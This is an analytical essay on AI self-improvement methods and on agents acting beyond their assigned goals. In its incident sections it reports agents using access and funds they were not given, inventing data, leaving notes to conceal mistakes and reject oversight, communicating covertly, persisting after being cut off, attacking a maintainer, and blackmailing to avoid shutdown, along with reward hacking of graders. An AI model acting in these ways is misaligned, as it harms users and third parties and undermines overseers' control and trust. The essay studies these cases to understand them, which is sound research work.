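Zhao and colleagues tested the resulting models on nine human-written benchmarks, three in coding and six in mathematics. They used several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and one version of Meta's Llama. The scores below are the average of the coding and mathematics results.

| Starting model | Weights | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
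| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (general) | 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-weight coding model improved from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, although it had practised only on code. Its overall score of 50.4 beat the best comparable system, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 human-selected problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the general version of Qwen, and Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started from that version. Several systems trained on human-selected mathematics problems also scored higher in mathematics. These results suggest that self-written puzzles were about as useful as human-selected ones.

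"Zero data" describes only this stage of training, since Qwen and Llama had already learned from vast amounts of human text. Llama's small gain suggests the method's success depends heavily on what a model has already learned. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable answers mainly sharpens reasoning the original model could already produce.

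Training the model to pose good problems also contributed only a small part of its improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, not the proposer, the general Qwen model scored 45.4 instead of 46.8, keeping about four-fifths of its 7-point gain.

### The "uh-oh moment"

During training, the Llama model wrote a plan for an extremely convoluted Python function and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report several worrying passages from the model and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

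The passage is weak evidence that the model had an aim of its own. The model had been told to write a difficult puzzle for a "test subject" as an "I.Q. test", so outsmarting the reader was close to the assignment, and its plan was for a puzzle. The more practical worry is that the reward depends only on the puzzle, not on the reasoning behind it. If a puzzle scores well, training makes the whole response more likely, including any hostile remarks in the reasoning. The reward formula doesn't measure such remarks, so a person has to check for them.

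### Do the gains continue?

Python can check only problems that a program can settle. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without a checker. They used one copy of a model, the Challenger, to write mathematics questions and another, the Solver, to answer each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with that answer, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when three do and 0 when all ten do.

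This worked for a while. After three rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights improved from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics benchmarks. But when Huang and colleagues followed the same model for longer, its score rose from 48.1 after the first round to 49.1 after the third, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round. Larger models took longer to decline, but all eventually got worse.

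One cause is that the majority can be wrong. If six of ten answers are 12 and the right answer is 15, training rewards 12. Google's Gemini judged 71% of the majority answers right in the first round but only 42% in the fourth, as the questions became harder. Wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest model began to decline when 71% of its answers were still right, while the 4-billion-weight model kept improving until only 49% were.

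Another cause is repetition. *R-Diverse* (2026) finds that R-Zero compares questions only within a batch and only by their wording. It can therefore miss when a question about two trains and one about two water pumps require the same equation, or when a later round returns to types of question from an earlier one. The model then gets little new practice from the new questions.

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports that, in a coding task modelled on Absolute Zero, removing the filter on what enters training caused an irreversible collapse, whatever the reward. The same happened in a tiny artificial language, which rules out quirks of Python as the cause. Chen and colleagues conclude from this work that collapse normally follows when either the filter or the link between rewards and correct answers fails.

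### A loop that lasted 200 rounds

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) achieved the longest-lasting gains, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They had a model with 7 billion weights try to prove 3,323 mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. For each theorem the model had not yet proved, a second copy wrote a simpler, related one to practise on. A third copy, the Guide, scored these practice theorems for relevance and clarity.

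The Guide was needed because, without it, the problem-writer learned to earn the difficulty reward with theorems that were hard but taught the solver little. More than 80% of these practice theorems ended in strings of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems. With the Guide, the model kept improving for 200 rounds, by which point it had proved more of the original theorems than a model with 671 billion weights. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had eight attempts at each theorem in every round and trained on them as it went, while the larger model had four attempts at each in total.

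The theorems that people had chosen mattered more than the Guide. Removing only the Guide lowered the share of theorems that Bailey and colleagues expected the model to prove eventually from 67.1% to 65.5%. When they also stopped showing the problem-writer which theorems remained unproved, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Even the Guide contained human judgement, because the researchers had read many practice theorems and adjusted its instructions to penalise the flaws they saw. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly mixes a few human examples back into R-Zero's loop.

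So the gains from training a model on problems it writes itself usually level off or reverse, and the best known way to prolong them is to bring back some human direction.

### The five questions

| Question | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Bailey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | The researchers, through the reward formulas | The researchers, through the reward formulas | The researchers, who also choose the theorems to prove |
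| Who supplies the data? | The model writes the puzzles; Python supplies the answers | The model supplies both questions and answers | People supply the target theorems; the model writes the practice ones |
| Who decides when an update happens? | The researchers' training program, for 500 steps | The researchers' training program, in rounds | The researchers' training program, in rounds |
| Who tests the result before use? | The researchers, on benchmarks written by people | The researchers, on benchmarks written by people | The researchers, by counting proofs that Lean accepts |
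| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | Somewhat; the proposer learns to write more useful puzzles | For a few rounds, then performance falls | Yes, for 200 rounds, while the learning method stays the same |

The main difference from ordinary fine-tuning is where the data comes from. None of these systems updates its weights while people are using it.

The last row shows the closest these systems come to recursive self-improvement. A problem-writer that has learned from earlier rounds produces better practice material for later ones. In R-Zero, the 4-billion-weight model scored 49.9 with a trained Challenger and 45.0 with an untrained one. But the system cannot change its reward formula, its learning rule or its own design, so it improves only one part of its own training process.

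### Why a self-proposed task is not a self-set goal

Zhao and colleagues write that their system's tasks and goals are "entirely self-generated by the learner", which is true if a goal means a single puzzle. But every puzzle in Absolute Zero is a step in the assigned task of getting better at reasoning about code, so none is a self-set goal.

People fixed the reward and the domain, and set training to stop after step 500. The model could not change any of these. It could choose between puzzles about sorting and matrices, but a poem would fail the Python check and earn a penalty.

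Gaming the reward does not turn a task into a self-set goal either. Bailey and colleagues' problem-writer produced convoluted theorems that nobody wanted, because they scored well on a flawed formula that people had written.

Even so, this kind of training could leave a model with an aim that nobody intended. Rewarding a model thousands of times for writing puzzles that a solver gets wrong might teach it to make things difficult in general. One sign would be that the finished model kept writing needlessly obscure code when users asked for something simple. Benchmark scores would not reveal this habit, because they measure whether answers are right.

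### What would have to change

A model could learn its own reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting a future system learn how to turn a proposal into a valid problem, a step that fixed Python checks now handle. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, so that a model also evaluates the answers. If the judge changed along with the models it judged, the standard of success could drift away from what people wanted. Zhao and colleagues chose Python partly because models can exploit a learned judge's mistakes.

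Self-written tasks have also begun to spread to other domains. *Agent0* (2025) applies them to an agent that uses tools, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) to one that searches for information. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies them to models that interpret images, and raised one model's average on visual mathematics from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts open-ended writing, where there may be no single right answer. In mathematics, a checker already exists, so the problem-writer only has to write a question. In robotics, as Bailey and colleagues point out, it would also have to supply a goal, a place to attempt it and a way to score the attempt. A model that supplied all three would be making most of the choices that people made in Absolute Zero.

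A company could remove the stopping point by letting such a loop run indefinitely in a released product. The model would then choose its problems, its standards and how long to continue. People would still have given it an assignment, though little more than "get better". A system that pursues a goal nobody assigned is more likely to appear among agents carrying out tasks.

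## Agents that act without an assigned goal or beyond it

When an AI agent does something that nobody asked for, a self-set goal is only one possible explanation. Suppose a company asks an agent to make its website load faster, and the agent copies its own memory files to a second server. The server may belong to the website, and copying the files may have been an ordinary part of the job. The agent may have used the server without permission because doing so would speed up the work. The instructions may have described an AI that was about to lose its memory, and the agent may have continued a story familiar from science fiction. Or the agent may have a goal of its own and copy its memory whatever the task, even when asked to write invoices.

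Only the last of these would be a self-set goal. A log of the incident could look the same in all four cases, so investigators need further evidence.

| Reading | What explains the action | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A step toward the assigned task | It helps with the task and stays within the limits people set | The agent stops when the task no longer needs it |
| Over-persistence | It helps with the task but crosses a limit | The agent respects the limit when a permitted route is just as easy |
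| Role-play prompted by the setting | The instructions or surroundings suggest a character or a story | The action disappears when someone rewords the setting |
| An aim of the agent's own | Neither the task nor the setting calls for it | The action recurs across sessions and tasks, even at a cost to the task |

A mistake can also recur and harm the task, as when an agent misreads dates every day. An aim differs from a mistake because it is directed at a result, so if someone blocks one way of reaching that result, the agent looks for another.

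### Agents with no task

The most direct way to look for self-set goals is to give an agent no task. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* with six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note that the software fed into the next one. The agent could save text to a memory and message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It could not run code or act on the outside world.

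In seven of the 18 runs, including all those with GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One o3 agent started by reading about ant colonies, invented a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warning signals, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by tracing the code without running it. In another seven runs, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature. In the other four, it experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its memory.

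Nobody assigned the ant colony project specifically, but it was a step in the agent's assigned task, which was to explore. The system prompt, the standing instructions the agent received at the start of each cycle, described an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. Unlike the self-proposed tasks in Absolute Zero, however, the project served no fixed reward.

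The philosophical runs fit role-play better. The prompt told the agent that it existed in cycles and that an operator hosted it, which resembles the opening of a story about a machine that wonders what it is. The operator also contributed by mentioning being mortal, after which one Opus agent wrote about how a finite existence creates meaning. Szeider attributes all three patterns to the models' training text and does not claim that the models are self-aware.

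GPT-5 always built things and Opus always philosophised, but both received the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain the difference. Training seems to have left each model with its own default activity when it has no assigned task. A researcher could test whether such a default amounts to a goal by interrupting the agent with a real task and seeing whether it returned to its old project at the task's expense.

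No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little opportunity to do so in ten cycles with a notebook and a message box.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village gives agents far more freedom. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI can do, launched it in April 2025 with four agents, each with its own computer and access to a shared chat. By the time Asterisk published *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, 27 agents were running eight hours a day. The organisers set a goal, such as opening a merchandise shop, for one to three weeks at a time. Every few weeks, they let each agent choose its own goal.

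The first of these free weeks to leave a detailed record began on 6 October 2025. The kickoff message in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) encouraged each agent to pick a goal and pursue it, alone or with others. Over 15 hours of running time, the agents made generative art, news digests and a bot that fetched pictures from NASA. They also spent a lot of effort on supposed platform faults, most of which were their own mistakes with buttons and menus.

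The same thing happened in December. According to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025), the agents began the week by writing elaborate documentation of supposed bugs, until an organiser told them that most were user error. They then built dashboards and wrote rules for managing their own memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive one file. In another run, the agents elected a leader to choose everyone's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that the vote ended in a three-way tie, DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff, and the agents spent three days fixing a text adventure game in which each repair introduced new bugs.

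In February 2026 the organisers again invited the agents to pick anything to do, but urged them not to sleep, wait or monitor. One agent proposed a digital time capsule of the Village. AI Digest's summary, which Claude wrote and which may contain errors, describes a burst of productivity that week. The instruction to keep busy explains much of that burst.

As in Szeider's runs, choosing a goal was the assignment. The projects were also the sort of thing a helpful assistant might suggest to a user with free time. Unlike Szeider's runs, the Village allows a test of persistence, because the organisers assign a new goal afterwards. An agent that kept returning to its time capsule during a week meant for charity fundraising would be persisting to the detriment of its assigned task. But the agents share a chat, people send them messages, and the mix of models changes, so even that would be hard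 to interpret. Adam Binksmith, who runs the project, told the science magazine Shaastra that it resembles an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study.

Shaastra also describes Emergence World, a simulation by the company Emergence AI, whose agents formed governments, committed crimes and began romances. The obvious reading is role-play, because a simulated society supplies roles such as ruler, thief and lover, and the models were trained on many stories about all three. The company uses the simulations to learn how to notice when a working agent drifts from its goals.

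### An agent that cut its own costs

Agents with a definite task provide a clearer baseline because observers can compare what the agent did with what people asked for. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes the first experiment of a project called CRUX. In early 2026, a group of 17 researchers had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a popular scaffold for long-running agents. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count avoidable requests for human help.

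The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. The researchers had set the agent to check for news every five minutes, and at first the checks cost $35 an hour because the model reread its whole working context each time. Partway through the wait, the agent began handing the checks to subagents, which are helper agents with less to read, and keeping shorter daily memory files. The cost dropped to $3 an hour. The whole wait cost about $975, compared with $8,400 at the original rate.

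Kapoor and colleagues say that the agent made the change without input or instruction from them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) calls it an "emergent optimization". The change is most naturally read as a step toward the assigned task, because the agent had to keep watching for Apple's decision, the new routine did this more cheaply, and nobody had forbidden it. If the agent had a separate aim of saving money, it would presumably also have cut spending in ways that hurt the app, for example by skipping checks and missing a question from Apple's reviewers.

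In the same run, the agent entered a fictional phone number in Apple's form, although it had asked the researchers for help when it could not find its login details. It may have been over-persistent, making a false statement to finish the form, perhaps because the researchers were counting requests for help. Or it may have been role-playing, since a made-up number is a reasonable thing to enter in what it had been told was a test. Repeating the run without mentioning an evaluation would help to separate these explanations. Kapoor and colleagues did the original run only once, and they found the phone number only when they later reviewed the logs.

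### OpenAI's incident reports

The most serious cases come from OpenAI. In September 2026 the company introduced a voluntary framework for reporting when its agents pursue unintended objectives. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six reports under the framework. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) gives the total as 19 by 16 October. Most of the incidents date from May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. The readings in the table are judgements based on the published accounts, not OpenAI's labels.

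| What people had asked for | What the agent did | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| An answer to a research task | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it | Over-persistence |
| Completion of a test task | Paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it | Over-persistence |
| Earnings figures for a California county | Used exposed credentials without permission, failed to find the figures, and invented some | Over-persistence |
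| An answer with a web source | Worked out the answer itself, then uploaded a file so that it had something to cite | Over-persistence |
| Work using only local files | Put files on public websites so that other agents could read them | Over-persistence |
| Work on tasks in a training run | Left notes telling its future self to conceal mistakes | Over-persistence, possibly an aim of its own |
| Work on tasks in another training run | Left notes telling its future self not to be subservient to people | Role-play, possibly an aim of its own |

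In the first five cases, the action served the task. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they had not simply misunderstood the limits. The agent that downloaded the hospital data wrote several times about whether this was ethical. The one that found the wallet wrote about whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned" and went ahead. Written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, but here it is consistent with what the agents did.

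OpenAI called the agent in the hospital case "highly persistent". Its account also suggests a cause, which is that a second AI model grading the work did not consistently mark answers obtained in this way as wrong. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when a scoring program misses cheating, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds one time in five, while cheating always produces the right answer but the grader catches half of the cheats. If a right answer scores 1 and a failure or a detected cheat scores 0, honest attempts average 0.2 and cheating averages 0.5. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the cheating, though nobody wanted it. OpenAI has since improved its grading, extended its monitoring to all such training and testing, and cut its models off from the live internet during both.

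Some agents also communicated where they were not supposed to. One OpenAI report describes agents using an internal software store as a message board. In September, outside researchers exposed another incident, in which agents used a nearly dormant German programming wiki the same way for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026). The agents made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki incident because it was similar to ones it had already shared.

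The agents' message board on the software store could have lasted two months without any single aim persisting across sessions, if one agent after another found it useful for its current task. The content of the messages matters more than how long they continued. The agents exchanged progress reports and requests for help, and one agent read that others had found its task impossible and took this as evidence that its own answer would be incomplete. These messages were about assigned work, so over-persistence explains them well enough. It would be much harder for over-persistence to explain messages about avoiding retraining or about a project that nobody had assigned.

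The notes about subservience are the best candidate for a goal that an agent set for itself. A model in training for an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra left such notes 27 times. In one, it told its future self that it did not "answer to corporations or governments" and should see the user as an equal. Refusing to be subservient does not help with ordinary tasks, and the model meant the notes to influence later work. Notes like these could carry a goal from one session to the next.

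Yet the notes also include language about being free from the roles "that bind other chatbots", which resembles the prompts people share online to make a chatbot drop its rules, so the model may have been imitating one. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, considers 27 occurrences relatively infrequent but worth investigating. It would help to know whether sessions that read the notes then defied their instructions, and whether the model wrote the notes again after someone had deleted them. If both happened, the model would be acting on the notes, so it would matter little whether they began as imitation.

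### Counting incidents in public

A company's reports cover only what it finds and decides to publish. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for incidents that users had reported themselves. It covers "scheming", which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and related behaviour such as open disobedience.

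The researchers collected 3.39 million posts from the social network X, dating from October 2025 to March 2026, that mentioned AI and a problem and contained a screenshot or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline cases, screened the posts and kept 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored these from 0 to 9. For a score of 5, the evidence had to be clear, and scheming or something related to it had to be a more plausible explanation than a mundane one. After the researchers merged duplicates, 698 incidents remained.

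Of these, 516 scored exactly 5, which can be given for partial evidence or a minor offence. Thirty scored 7 or more and none scored 9. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed slightly better with two experts' combined scores than the experts' scores agreed with each other.

The one incident that scored 8 involved an agent that offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later released the system prompt, which did not explicitly call for such a post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat the post as an attempt to get the code accepted, which would make it over-persistence. Role-play is also plausible, because the internet is full of angry posts by programmers whose code was rejected. The agent would look more like it had set its own goal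 if it had kept attacking Shambaugh after its owner gave it different work.

In another case, an operator took away an agent's access to a chat service, and the agent found a way to keep posting. Again the agent may only have been trying to finish its assignment, but this time the operator had clearly decided to stop it. Several coding assistants put code into live use although their instructions prohibited it, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that training may have given specialised coding models an implicit goal of coding. Nobody would have assigned that goal, and it would fall on the border between over-persistence and a self-set goal. A researcher could test for it by assigning a problem best solved without writing code, such as deleting an unneeded feature, and checking whether the assistant wrote code anyway.

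Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. New and more independent agents came out during those months, and more people used them, so the increase doesn't show that a given model became more likely to misbehave. Also, nobody outside the AI companies knows how many conversations went normally.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, is a smaller collection with fuller records. It lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, 18 of them from METR's own tests. Twenty-five combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. An agent protecting an aim of its own would have reason to do both, so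 this is some evidence that these agents were not doing that, though they may have lacked the ability. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases.

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about how to detect a loss of control. They found most support for two signs in an agent's output: doing far more than the task requires, and using very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Both signs would catch an over-persistent agent as readily as one with its own aims, but they are useful for deciding which logs to read first.

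### Do researchers see intentions that are not there?

Calling an agent's behaviour "scheming" or "deception" implies a judgement about what the agent was trying to do. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that safety researchers make this judgement too easily. They compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic researchers took striking anecdotes as proof of language. In their view, scheming research also relies on anecdotes, lacks adequate controls, and describes a model's output in terms of beliefs and desires without a theory of when those terms apply.

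The criticism is strongest when researchers write the scenario. In an Anthropic experiment, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and role-play is hard to rule out when the setting contains a threat and a secret. Anthropic has since added simulations in which agents covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud. It says these are not real-world incidents and calls them early warning signs.

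Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept many criticisms of this kind, including that experiments can encourage the behaviour they report and can confuse what a model can do with what it tends to do. They respond by studying ordinary use. Nobody designed a test to provoke the agent that attacked Shambaugh, and a deleted database is lost whatever the reason for the deletion. They add that incompetence will become a less convincing explanation as models get better at following complicated instructions.

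This answers the complaint about artificial settings, but not the one about reading intentions into behaviour. A screenshot rarely shows the full instructions, and the study relies on a language model to judge whether scheming is the more likely explanation. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the boundary between following instructions badly and pursuing different goals "inherently blurred", and say that mistakes may better explain several of the most harmful incidents. They also found some role-play in ordinary use, where Gemini models mistook real conversations for tests and adjusted their answers accordingly.

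Companies can run the controls Summerfield demands, because they hold the full instructions and logs for their own incidents. They can rerun the same agent with the task withdrawn, the setting reworded or a permitted route added. A few dozen reruns of the subservience notes case would provide better evidence about self-set goals than several hundred more screenshots.

### The five questions

| Question | Szeider's agents | The CRUX agent | OpenAI's agents in training |
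|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the objective? | Szeider asks for exploration; the agent picks the topic | The researchers | OpenAI, through tasks and graders |
| Who supplies the data? | No training takes place; the agent writes its own memory | No training takes place; the agent writes its own memory files | The agents' own attempts, which graders score |
| Who decides when an update happens? | The weights stay fixed; the agent edits its memory at will | The weights stay fixed; the agent edits its memory at will | OpenAI's training program |
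| Who tests the result before use? | Nobody checks a note before the next cycle uses it | Nobody checks the memory files first; the researchers look in once a day | OpenAI, though it found several incidents only months later |
| Does the result make the next round of improvement better? | Not the method of improvement, though notes carry work forward | Not the method of improvement, though later checks cost less | Not by itself; later versions may get better at the tasks, or at cheating that graders miss |

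If OpenAI's graders rewarded work that followed the notes about concealing mistakes, training could build the habit into the weights, and deleting the notes would no longer help.

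## Models that write changes to their own weights

Human-written software usually calculates how a model's weights should change. Between June 2025 and November 2026, several research teams had models do parts of this work. At first, the models chose their training material and settings, and ordinary training then updated the weights. Later models wrote new values for their weights directly.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

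Fine-tuning a model on one short text teaches it little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights questions about encyclopedia passages without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly before fine-tuning on each passage and 33.5% afterward. Yang also calls learning from small specialised texts highly data-inefficient.

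In their system, SEAL, the model writes study notes before it trains. If a passage reports that a bridge opened in 1932 after nine years of work, for example, the model might note that building began around 1923. Zweiger and colleagues call such notes a self-edit. In some tasks, the self-edit also contains training settings. SEAL has two loops, one inside the other:

1. In the inner loop, the model writes a self-edit, software fine-tunes a copy of the model on it, and the copy answers questions about the passage from memory.
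2. In the outer loop, software compares five self-edits for each passage, keeps the one whose copy scored best, and fine-tunes the model to write more like it.

The inner loop teaches the copy what is in a passage, and the outer loop teaches the model to write useful notes. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
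|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The outer loop added 7.3 points with one passage at a time, about as much as the untrained notes had, but only 2.8 points with 200 passages together.

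Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. A Llama model with 1 billion weights chose from a list of options whether to add rotated or resized copies of the examples, how many times to train on them, and what learning rate to use. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the loop. Without any weight change, the model got no answers right.

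The ARC test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, so 72.5% means 29 successful attempts out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings. Settings designed by people solved all of them, so SEAL learned to approach that result but could not improve on it.

SEAL is slow because judging one self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A single round of the outer loop used 50 passages, with five self-edits for each passage and three repeats of each self-edit. Those 750 training runs took about six hours on two high-end chips. The gains levelled off after two rounds. SEAL also needs somebody to supply questions about every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these too, but it would then be writing the questions used to judge its own self-edits.

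### Forgetting earlier lessons

SEAL normally discarded each changed copy after testing it. To see what happens when changes accumulate, Zweiger and colleagues updated one model on a series of passages and, after each update, retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell but did not collapse.

This is catastrophic forgetting, of which the one-weight model was a simple example. SEAL's reward depended only on the current passage, so the outer loop did not favour self-edits that caused less forgetting.

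Zweiger and colleagues suggest reducing the reward when older scores fall, or confining each update to changes that barely affect earlier answers. The penalty would require more testing as the model learned, since a full check after 1,000 updates would cover 1,000 passages. It would also protect only what somebody still tested, which matters for a model that people use for thousands of different tasks.

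### What a low-rank edit does

In SEAL, the model chose what to learn, but gradient descent still set the weights. In a blog post on 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described an alternative they called weight-space programming. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) defines this as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights directly, without gradient descent. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes one demonstration in which a model edited 0.016% of the weights of a small Qwen model, raising that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

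Many of these edits are low-rank, meaning a few simple patterns describe the whole change. A language model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and grids of weights called matrices turn one list into the next. A direction is a pattern across such a list. One useful direction is the average difference between the model's internal state when an answer is going well and when it is going badly. An edit can weaken that pattern in a matrix's output without changing the rest of the output.

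Suppose a matrix has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8). The following steps halve the matrix's output along that direction:

1. Add 0.6 times the first row to 0.8 times the second, which gives (3, 4).
2. Multiply (3, 4) by 0.6 and by 0.8, which gives the rows (1.8, 2.4) and (2.4, 3.2).
3. Subtract half of these rows from the original ones.

| | First row | Second row | Output for the input (1, 1) |
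|---|---|---|---|
| Original matrix | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Change | −0.9, −1.2 | −1.2, −1.6 | −2.1, −2.8 |
| Edited matrix | 4.1, −1.2 | −1.2, 3.4 | 2.9, 2.2 |

The amount of output along the unwanted direction, which is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, falls from 7 to 3.5. The amount along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stays at −1.

Both rows of the change are multiples of (3, 4), so the change has rank one, and one row and one column are enough to describe it. This saves nothing in a matrix with four entries, but in a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, a rank-one edit needs 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Adding several such edits gives a higher rank.

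A low-rank edit can still cause forgetting. The edit in the example halves the pattern in everything that passes through the matrix, including answers where the pattern was useful.

### A model that edited itself

In the MIT demonstration, a strong model edited a weak one. Later in November, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described "self-rewriting", in which a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights edited itself. The model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a programming workspace where it could inspect and replace its weights. It could also request 20 runs of itself, for example to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems. Software prevented it from using gradients or training. During a session, the edits changed only the version being tested, and the model making them stayed frozen.

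The model's most visible fault was that it often failed to finish its answers. A third of them reached the limit of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). In one, the model repeated a single sentence 549 times.

Fan and colleagues report eight sessions in their main experiment. Before the model submitted an edit, software tested it on practice problems that the model could not read, and the model then chose whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew from the other five. Fan and colleagues then tested these edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each problem.

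| Session | Edit | Gain in the check before submission (points) | Accuracy on new problems | Gain on new problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original weights | – | 57.2% | – |
| 1 | Raised one kind of setting by 3.0 in seven layers | 2.5 | 57.8% | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | Reversed and strengthened one direction in the last layer | 6.6 | 61.3% | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | Raised the same kind of setting as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 63.8% | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

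The edit from session 8 was simple. It raised a setting that affects how quickly certain layers lose earlier information. The model's stated reason was that faster loss would keep long reasoning from getting stuck. Of 3,920 pairs of answers, 439 were right only with the edit and 182 only without it, a gain too large to be due to chance.

But the edit seems to have helped the model finish its answers rather than reason better. The share of answers cut off by the length limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy among finished answers stayed at about 86%. Most of the unfinished answers were not stuck in a loop, so a higher limit might have let the model finish some of the same answers without changing its weights.

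The results also don't show improvements building on one another. Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of "the model in use" only rises over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. If the sessions had run in reverse order, accuracy would have jumped to 63.8% and then fallen to 61.3% and 57.8%. The check before submission would not have prevented this, since it gave the best and worst edits the same score.

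### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family. The 2-billion-weight model never made an edit, and once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, solved no problems in any of its tests of the edits, and eventually withdrew them. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

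Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they gave each smaller model only one session on its own weights. Testing in those sessions was slow because every test allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens. The largest model also failed to improve under that limit. It succeeded after Fan and colleagues cut the limit during sessions to 4,096 tokens, which let it run more tests. They did not run the smaller models with the lower limit.

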